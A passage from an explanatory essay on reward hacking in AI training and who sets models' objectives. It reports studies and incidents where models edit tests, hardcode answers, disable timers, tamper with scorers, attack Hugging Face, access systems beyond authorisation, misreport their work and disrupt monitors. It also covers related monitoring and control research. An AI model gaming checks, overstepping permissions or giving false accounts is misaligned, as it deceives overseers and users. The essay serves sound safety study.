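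The engineers had therefore foreseen two ways to fool the judge, and another emerged during training. DeepSeek does not say what it was. DeepSeek limited the model's exposure to the judge by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. This worked around the flaw but did not remove it. Having Codeforces as an independent measure also helped. If only the quality of conversation had suffered, the damage would have been harder to notice, because the obvious way to measure it was the judge itself.

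*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, describes a stranger case at OpenAI. The company trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, a harmless habit that nobody had chosen. The habit spread when OpenAI used those models' answers to train new ones.

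### How a rule can fail

DeepSeek used a rule-based reward for R1-Zero partly because it is harder to exploit during training than a learned judge, which has to score any text. But a rule checks only what somebody thought to check. Suppose the task is to write a program that recognises leap years, and the verifier tests it on 2019, 2020 and 2024. A correct program passes, but a program that accepts every year divisible by four also passes, even though it is wrong about 1900. A program that contains the line "if the year is 2020 or 2024, answer yes" passes too. The second program is an honest mistake and the third is a hack, but all three earn the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls responses that satisfy the verifier but fail the task "accepted errors".

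GRPO scores attempts at a problem against each other, and this can let incorrect programs that pass the tests take over. Suppose that in 16 attempts at a hard problem, one program solves it, three hack the tests by recognising the test cases, and 12 fail. Each of the four that pass gets an advantage of +1.73, so the hacks together get three times as much reinforcement as the honest solution. If training continues until 15 attempts hack and one solves the problem, all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the reward does nothing to reduce the hacking. On an easy problem, where honest solutions outnumber hacks, the honest solutions get more reinforcement in total. Hacking should therefore be most common on hard tasks.

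*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports an experiment in which a language model's reward from the verifier rose while its correctness fell, and a correction reversed the trend. The paper also establishes limits on how well the verifier's feedback alone can reveal the errors it accepts. An accepted hack and a correct solution both receive a reward of 1, so someone has to examine the task in another way to tell them apart.

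The flaw can also lie in the verifier's own code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives as examples a verifier that runs only the tests the model can see and one that accepts a program's printed output as proof that it works. It proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many odd inputs, to find such defects before training starts. Answer keys can also be wrong, and the reward then favours a model that guesses the key over one that solves the problem. When a model works as an agent that runs commands on a computer, the scoring program may be on the same computer, where the model can read or change it.

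### Lists that pass for rules

Some verifiers accept wrong answers even though they have no bugs. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the rule to those same trains and checks the directions, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one instead of finding a rule.

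To detect output that lists trains by name instead of giving a rule, the researchers renamed the trains and applied the model's output again. A rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because its names no longer exist.

Models trained on verifiable rewards, including the GPT-5 family and the open-weight OLMo-3, often produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and a reasoning model called Ministral, which had no such training, never did. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 lists in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none when set to low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

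These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so the comparison can't establish the cause. A second experiment gives much stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of one base model using OLMo-3's published method and changed only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, a gap opened midway through training between how many outputs passed and how many still passed after the trains were renamed, and it kept widening. With a verifier that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero.

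GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule ("a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or ..."). Helff and colleagues suspect that pressure to conceal the shortcut caused this. But the task asks for a rule, so the model may only have been following the required format. The researchers also tested only one kind of puzzle.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

In the train puzzles, a model might produce a list because it misunderstood the question. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) leaves less room for misunderstanding because it alters the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so a model's pass rate measures how often it cheats and should ideally be zero.

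GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, when one test had a wrong value, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value. The open-weight model Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, which the prompt forbade. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as writing programs that counted how often the test had called them and gave a different answer the second time.

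Part of this has an innocent explanation. Programmers often treat tests as the real specification, so a model that finds a conflict between the tests and the instructions might reasonably follow the tests. That would account for high rates when the prompt is only to implement the function and pass all tests. But the SWE-bench figures come from a strict prompt. In the LiveCodeBench version of that prompt, Zhong and colleagues told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape its code around the test.

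Small changes to the set-up made a large difference, as the share of impossible tasks that each model passed shows:

| Change | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones (LiveCodeBench) | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for a human (SWE-bench) | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all the models but also made them worse at ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored ordinary performance and stopped the test editing, but some subtler cheating continued.

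### Cheating that a model can recognise

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of new AI models, repeatedly found impossibly high scores in its own evaluations. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed, and disabled the timer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks, and in every run on one research task. METR's research tasks are difficult, and they let the model read the whole scoring program, which may have prompted the behaviour.

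METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan in the timing task fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so the model could not identify every hack.

METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
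| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs and means very little. But o3 clearly kept hacking when told not to. This looks inconsistent with ImpossibleBench, where strict instructions worked well on GPT-5 and fairly well on o3. The strict prompt there may have worked better because it told the model to stop and report the problem, while "do not cheat" gives the model no alternative to trying to earn a score on a hard task.

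METR notes in a footnote that the model received no reward for its score on these tests, because METR was not training it. Its behaviour is therefore evidence of what it had learned from earlier rewards and carried into a new setting. METR also considers the behaviour relatively benign, since the model described its methods openly and its programs usually failed in obvious ways. It may have treated the tasks as a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. The people METR paid to attempt the same tasks had a financial reason to cheat, and METR knows of only one who did so in this way, although people had simpler methods available, such as starting the clock late.

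A year later, cheating had become frequent enough to spoil the measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gives three answers:

| How METR scores the runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
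| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which suggests that the model cheated heavily on the hardest tasks. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows, so the rate depends partly on how clearly the instructions ruled those strategies out.

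METR found some reassurance in how overt the misbehaviour was, since it suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. It would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication, and METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

More capable models sometimes cheat less. Zhong and colleagues found that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, and Rogero cites another benchmark on which more capable models hacked less overall. Cheating also occurs outside tests. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined records of people using AI to write software and judged nearly 2% of the sessions to contain flagrant or highly consequential cheating, such as false claims of success.

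### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A habit of fooling tests would matter less if it stayed there. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL", an experiment on whether it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the design and repeat it with open models. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The experiment has three steps:

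1. The researchers give a model knowledge of a few ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem. In one version they train it on synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that describe these tricks. In the other they describe the tricks in the prompt and ask the model not to use them.
2. They apply reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the tricks work. Anthropic used environments from its own production training.
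3. Once the model has learned to cheat, they test it on six evaluations that have nothing to do with passing programming tests.

According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased other misconduct by Anthropic's model on the unrelated evaluations, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Training on the documents alone had not had this effect, so the change seems to have come from cheating rather than from reading about it.

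In a method called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. Rogero describes this as one of the more successful remedies for the spread of misconduct. The usual explanation is that a model with permission to cheat is following instructions when it cheats, so training strengthens obedience as well as cheating. Rogero notes that the reasons for the method's success are poorly understood, that other researchers have found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defences.

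If the explanation is right, changing a sentence in the prompt can give models different tendencies even when the reward and the loophole stay the same. The experiment on honest solutions by Azarbal and colleagues also suggested this. This would partly support and partly weaken the claim that developers set objectives, because the prompt gives them another means of influence, but the reward they wrote does not by itself determine what the model learns from it.

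The design is partly artificial, because the researchers supplied the tricks and used tasks on which those tricks worked. Golechha and colleagues think supplying the tricks is realistic enough, since documents about reward hacking could easily end up in ordinary training text. Anthropic mixed its documents with ordinary text in various proportions, whereas the British team usually trained on the documents alone, which no commercial developer would do.

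The British team used two sizes of OLMo-3 and two of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. When the prompt described the tricks, all four models learned to use them under most settings, although it also asked them not to. With the documents, only the two OLMo-3 models learned to cheat. The table shows how often they then misbehaved. The two runs at each size differed only in their random seed.

| Model and run | Misconduct overall | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
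|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| 7 billion parameters, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 32 billion parameters, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| 32 billion parameters, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The overall figures are modest, and most of the misconduct came from the test on framing a colleague. Golechha and colleagues compared these models with others trained on the same tasks with the tricks disabled. The increase was significant for the larger model but less clear for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also become more prone to misconduct. In another experiment, which combined the documents with the prompt, the largest gpt-oss model misbehaved significantly less after training than its comparison models.

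Two of Anthropic's findings held up poorly. The documents alone made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning, so training on text about cheating may explain part of the spread to other misconduct. Inoculation prompting also gave unclear results, and on two of the tests the most misconduct came from models that had received such prompts. The replication used smaller models and a stricter judge, so it does not refute Anthropic's experiment. It suggests that a model cheats fairly reliably once it has learned about a trick that earns reward, and that the spread to other misconduct depends on details nobody has yet identified.

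### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Nearly all the evidence so far is open to Turner's objection that a model can exploit loopholes without pursuing reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2026) tests for that pursuit more directly by changing what a model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

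Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a situation where they could finish the task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that does what its developers want should follow the leadership's preference in each case, and a model that pursues reward should follow the grader's. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training rather than a prompt because a capable model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test.

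The models were unreleased versions of o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over part of the run, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted this.

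The researchers tested whether the late version was simply more suggestible and would have followed any authority that the documents described. They used harmless preferences about programming style on 14 sets of coding tasks. When the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, the model increasingly followed the grader as training went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the results hardly changed.

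The method's results also change when a model has learned to reward hack. Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. A belief about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. Teaching a model to cheat on tests therefore seems to make it attend more to graders in general, beyond teaching it a few specific tricks.

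Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a model that reliably prefers a higher score to a finished task. The late version of o3 is some evidence against him, because it usually left the task unfinished when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But that result comes from one environment, and the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. The measure also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of situations and not in others. These results also don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

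### The motive for the attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case happened outside any such experiment, in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began to communicate, and about 700 of them then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and chains of thought.

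METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the most common motive in the agents' own reasoning was to understand the scorer in order to trick it or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and shared computing infrastructure. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

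Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark. Their situation resembled ImpossibleBench, but with far more powerful models and much weaker containment. Working tasks and better sandboxes might well have stopped the incident, which supports LeCun's view that it was preventable. But according to METR, agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks, which does not support his statement that they were doing exactly what OpenAI had asked.

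Some agents accepted failure on their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. The goal that best explains these choices is something like "agents pass the scorer", which is odder than either the task OpenAI set or the selfish reward-seeking described in AI safety theory. Earlier training may provide an ordinary explanation. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and Rogero argues that OpenAI reinforced cooperative cheating by continuing to train the agents while the cheating was succeeding.

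These findings about motive depend on chains of thought, and a stated reason is not always the cause of an action. The records were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Still, the agents under study worked on the scorer for days, and that behaviour fits the reasons they gave.

### Bad tests or an aim nobody chose

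Engineers can reasonably reply that these are ordinary specification errors, in which the model satisfied an incomplete test, and that the remedy is a better test. The train puzzles are the best evidence for this view, because a better verifier prevented the shortcut entirely. In ImpossibleBench, a clearer prompt or an option to stop removed most of GPT-5's cheating. METR also recommends fixing the loophole when a monitor catches a model using it. Punishing the model may only teach it to cheat in ways that the monitor misses.

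This reply is probably right about where the behaviour comes from. If no loophole earns reward, training has no cheating to reinforce. The reply is less useful as a remedy, because someone has to find a loophole before it can be closed, and that gets harder as tasks get longer. Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on the larger ones. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands its agents were using to cheat, the agents tried other commands to get round the block.

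Better tests also come too late for a model that has already learned to look for loopholes. METR wrote its tasks independently of o3's training and gave no reward, but o3 still looked for ways to fool the scorer. Repairing the original verifier at that point would help the next model, while o3 would need further training to change.

The reply is weakest against the experiment with invented documents, which did not depend on a flawed test. A better test makes the grader agree with the developers more often, which leaves even less basis for training to favor a model that follows the developers over one that follows the grader.

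Hacking is also only limited evidence that a model has an aim nobody chose. A model with a steady desire for reward should pursue it wherever it can, but the evidence is less consistent. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks and 2.9% of another. Misconduct spread widely in some of the British team's runs and hardly at all in others. Most cases of hacking fit Belrose and Pope's account, in which different situations trigger many different habits, at least as well as they fit a single hidden goal.

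It fits less well for the late version of o3 and for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The grader's verdict explains these models' choices better than anything OpenAI is known to have wanted, and it explains new and varied behaviour as well as a repeated trick. In those settings it is reasonable to call the grader's approval an objective the models pursued. OpenAI chose the rewards that favoured this objective but did not choose the objective itself, so these cases count against both the authorship claim and the claim that AI systems have only the aims they were given. They count less against the correction claim, because OpenAI had not yet given that version of o3 any safety training.

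## Later training, release and who sets the objectives

Companies rarely release a model before giving it safety training, so a defender of the correction claim can reasonably ask people to judge the finished product. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 allow a comparison between a model without the later stages of training and a finished one. After pre-training, R1-Zero received only rule-based rewards, while R1 went through every stage that DeepSeek thought a usable model needed.

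### How DeepSeek built R1

R1 is not a repaired copy of R1-Zero. DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it again, using R1-Zero mainly as a source of examples. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct, readable responses. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote others to match, translating any mixed-language reasoning, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained the base model to imitate them.
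2. It applied reinforcement learning with R1-Zero's rules and the extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It sampled answers from the resulting model and kept only correct ones, leaving out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, and trained the base model afresh on the whole set.
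4. It ran 1,700 further steps of reinforcement learning. To limit reward hacking, it used learned judges of helpfulness and safety only in the last 400.

DeepSeek had the helpfulness judge score only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety judge, which DeepSeek trained on 106,000 labelled responses, scored both the answer and the reasoning. Scoring the reasoning gives DeepSeek some influence over what R1 writes while it works, but it could also teach a model to leave unsafe ideas unwritten.

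DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions about format) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended answers, scored by an AI judge) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

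These results support the view that developers design their models. DeepSeek disliked certain features of R1-Zero, chose examples without them, and got a model much closer to what it wanted. About two-thirds of the improvement on IF-Eval had appeared after training on a few thousand examples. The examples also lowered the mathematics scores. DeepSeek attributes this drop to the small size of the set. Later training stages made up the loss on AIME but not on CNMO, where R1 finished nine points below R1-Zero.

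DeepSeek chose R1's conversational style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, but DeepSeek preferred examples that used "I" because users find them more engaging. It acknowledges that this may lead people to trust the model too much, and says that R1's vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1's chatty expressions of self-doubt are therefore poor evidence of a model developing by itself.

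IF-Eval tests whether an answer has the required form, such as a set number of paragraphs. DeepSeek links the higher score to the instruction-following data it added in the later stages, so the model had been trained on this kind of task. The ArenaHard result has a similar weakness, because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness judge on comparisons that used ArenaHard's own prompt format. Part of the 17-point gain in the last stage may therefore come from learning to produce answers that such judges rate highly.

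None of these tests includes a case where what the user wants differs from what the grader rewards, so the scores can't show which of the two R1 pursues. R1 also still mixes languages, so the filtering didn't remove all of its unwanted behavior.

### Writing down the intended objective

A model that scores helpfulness learns from examples of better and worse answers, without anyone having to state what makes an answer better. Some developers now also describe the conduct they want in ordinary language. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution.

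Part of Anthropic's text became public before the company meant to release it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* recounts that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own intended character. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the description was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. Anthropic wanted Claude to understand the company's goals and reasoning so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself".

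Developers can train a model on such a document directly, as Anthropic did, or use it to produce and judge examples. OpenAI described the second approach in "Deliberative Alignment" (2024). Engineers put the relevant policy in the prompt, and the model reasons about it before answering. Another model picks out the responses that comply. The engineers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the selected examples, so that it learns to reason as if the policy were still there. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, using a judge that can read the policy.

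In an experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, a similar deletion made a model hack more, which suggests that training teaches a model whatever reasoning the responses contain. The method therefore depends on how well developers select those responses.

Among the methods in use, the claim that developers author a model's objectives is strongest when they write down what they want in full sentences and the model learns from that text. But the document records only the intended objective. The algorithm still increases a score, either for imitating examples or for satisfying a judge, so someone has to test whether the trained model pursues what the document describes.

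### How closely models follow the documents

Ahmed and colleagues carried out one such test in "SpecEval" (2025). They took more than 100 statements from developers' published guidelines, wrote prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, they found compliance gaps of up to 20%. This is a modest standard, since the judge may have the same blind spots as the model it is judging.

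Some failures may start in the guidelines that developers write for their models. In "Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models" (2025), Zhang and colleagues gave 12 leading models requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as a client's profits and fairness to others. They found more than 70,000 cases in which the models diverged significantly, and traced many to contradictions or gaps in the guidelines. If a developer has not decided which value comes first, the model's choice between them is not disobedience. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method from March 2026, which searches for categories of question that reliably make a model depart from its intended character.

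In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed a risk of misconduct this severe.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first thought the model believed this. Anthropic later restarted the model from various points in the record, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model kept going until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and says the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

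Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. People had set that task, so the finding supports the claim that AI systems have no aims beyond those people give them. But how much harm a model will do to finish a task is also part of what it pursues, and Anthropic had not chosen that level of recklessness.

Some evidence suggests that training can reduce it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. However, Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and it isn't sure how well behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour outside one.

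### Choosing a character

According to "The persona selection model" (Anthropic, 2026), a base model learns to continue the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, far more likely than the rest and refines it. In this account, each training example is also evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

The account would explain why Anthropic's model began to misbehave in other ways after it learned to cheat on tests, and why giving it permission to cheat reduced that misbehavior. Someone who cheats is probably untrustworthy in other ways, unless they were asked to cheat, in which case they may only be obliging. The British team's mixed results are a reason to be cautious about this account.

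If the account is right, developers can shape more behavior than they directly reward, because a well-chosen character will often behave sensibly in situations that no document covers. But they have less control than a reader might infer from their documents, because the model fills the gaps from training text they did not write and may associate a trait they want with one they don't. For example, a character trained to be eager to help might also be reluctant to admit that it failed.

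The account is probably least informative about models like R1-Zero. A reward for the right answer to an equation gives little information about character, because honest and dishonest people solve equations in the same way. Anthropic leaves open how completely the account describes a model, and whether it will still hold as developers use more reinforcement learning.

### Ten faults and a research team of agents

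The correction claim would be stronger if developers could fix a fault quickly once they had identified it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by giving AI agents ten faults to fix, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result.

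The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and ignoring a third. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities on three other tests.

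According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat proposals from 28 human researchers, although the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the improvement did not generalise, so this approach will probably not help much if a developer has only one way to measure a fault.

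Anthropic also tried the approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The released version closed 72%. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had reported similar success in March with an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias.

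This is the best recent evidence for the correction claim, though it has limits. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its newer title is more accurate because researchers already knew how to measure every fault in the study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that if a task is hard to supervise, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and the developers will wrongly believe that they have succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established benchmarks partly to avoid this danger.

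They also did not test whether the improvements last when a model goes through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They might not, since ordinary zero-RL erased the habit of writing "wait" that Kou and colleagues had trained into a model. Politeness or honesty might be harder to erase than a verbal habit, but a developer who trains a model in good conduct before using outcome rewards should check that the conduct survives.

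Some of the agents cheated, even though their task was to fix faults such as reward hacking and deception in other models. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records (2.4%), a manageable number, and the researchers excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

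### The model that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI's recent models show how a company with strong reasons to correct its models' behaviour does so. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a hard or impossible task and could succeed by going beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had made changes at several stages of Astra's development, from the composition of its pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

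OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

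A defender of the correction claim can point out that the process worked, because OpenAI tested the model, found the fault and gave up a launch. LeCun's comparison with airliners fits this case better than most, since aircraft makers also ground designs that fail tests.

However, OpenAI had apparently removed this kind of fault from GPT-6 Astra, and it came back in the next version without anyone intending it. The company still has to find out why. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks and less prone to giving up early, which is one possible reason. Jain said that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A reward for finished tasks would favour an agent that treats a missing permission as one more obstacle, unless the grader also checks for permission.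 Nobody has shown that this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the good results harder to interpret.

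### What DeepSeek gave away

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because nobody else had a copy. DeepSeek published R1-Zero without any of the later training stages, so anyone can run a model whose output DeepSeek itself considered hard to read. It also published R1, which people had downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American. If DeepSeek finds a fault in R1, it can publish a better version, but it can't replace the copies people already have.

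Some of DeepSeek's safety measures are not in the R1 files that people download. On DeepSeek's own service, a program checks each conversation for risky keywords, and DeepSeek-V3 reviews the flagged ones against written standards. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime and other sensitive subjects. R1 gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time without the system and 8.5% of the time with it. The system also raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek recommends that other companies build a similar system, but they decide whether to do so.

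They can also change the model. DeepSeek warns that further training could compromise R1's protections, and Transformer calls such guardrails trivial to remove from open-weight models. Chen and colleagues needed only half an hour of training on one chip to make small models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta and Google behave better, so making a model behave worse probably doesn't take much more.

The British team deliberately taught open models to cheat, but a small company could do the same by mistake if it trained R1 on its own software with tests nobody had examined carefully. The company might lack the staff or monitoring to notice.

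### Whose design is it?

In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity said that its experts had identified about 300 such subjects, that it had trained the model on about 40,000 prompts, and that the model reasoned about as well as before.

On those subjects, R1 1776 follows Perplexity's design. On most others it presumably still follows DeepSeek's, including the habit of writing "I". Both companies' training built on a base model that learned from web pages and e-books. The claim that developers set what an AI system pursues leaves unclear which developers are meant. Every one of these changes was a human decision, as a defender of the claim could answer, but no one person or company made all of them, and Perplexity trained R1 without knowing everything DeepSeek's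 training had put there.

Three companies trained a smaller version in turn. Meta made Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek trained it on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, and Perplexity then trained the result to remove the censorship. In "Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models" (2025), Rager and colleagues found that the uncompressed model resisted censorship, but some refusals in line with Chinese government policy came back in a compressed copy, which stores each parameter less precisely to save memory. People routinely compress models and don't expect it to change what a model will discuss. Perplexity's training had apparently covered up the earlier behaviour without completely removing it.

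R1 1776 also counts in favour of releasing weights. DeepSeek had no evident plan to remove these refusals, and Perplexity could do it only because it had the weights. If the original developer's aims are the problem, letting other people retrain the model is a remedy that users of a closed model don't have.

### Letting outsiders look

The more general argument for openness is that outsiders can find faults the developer missed or did not mention. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that unless developers share much of this process, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not".

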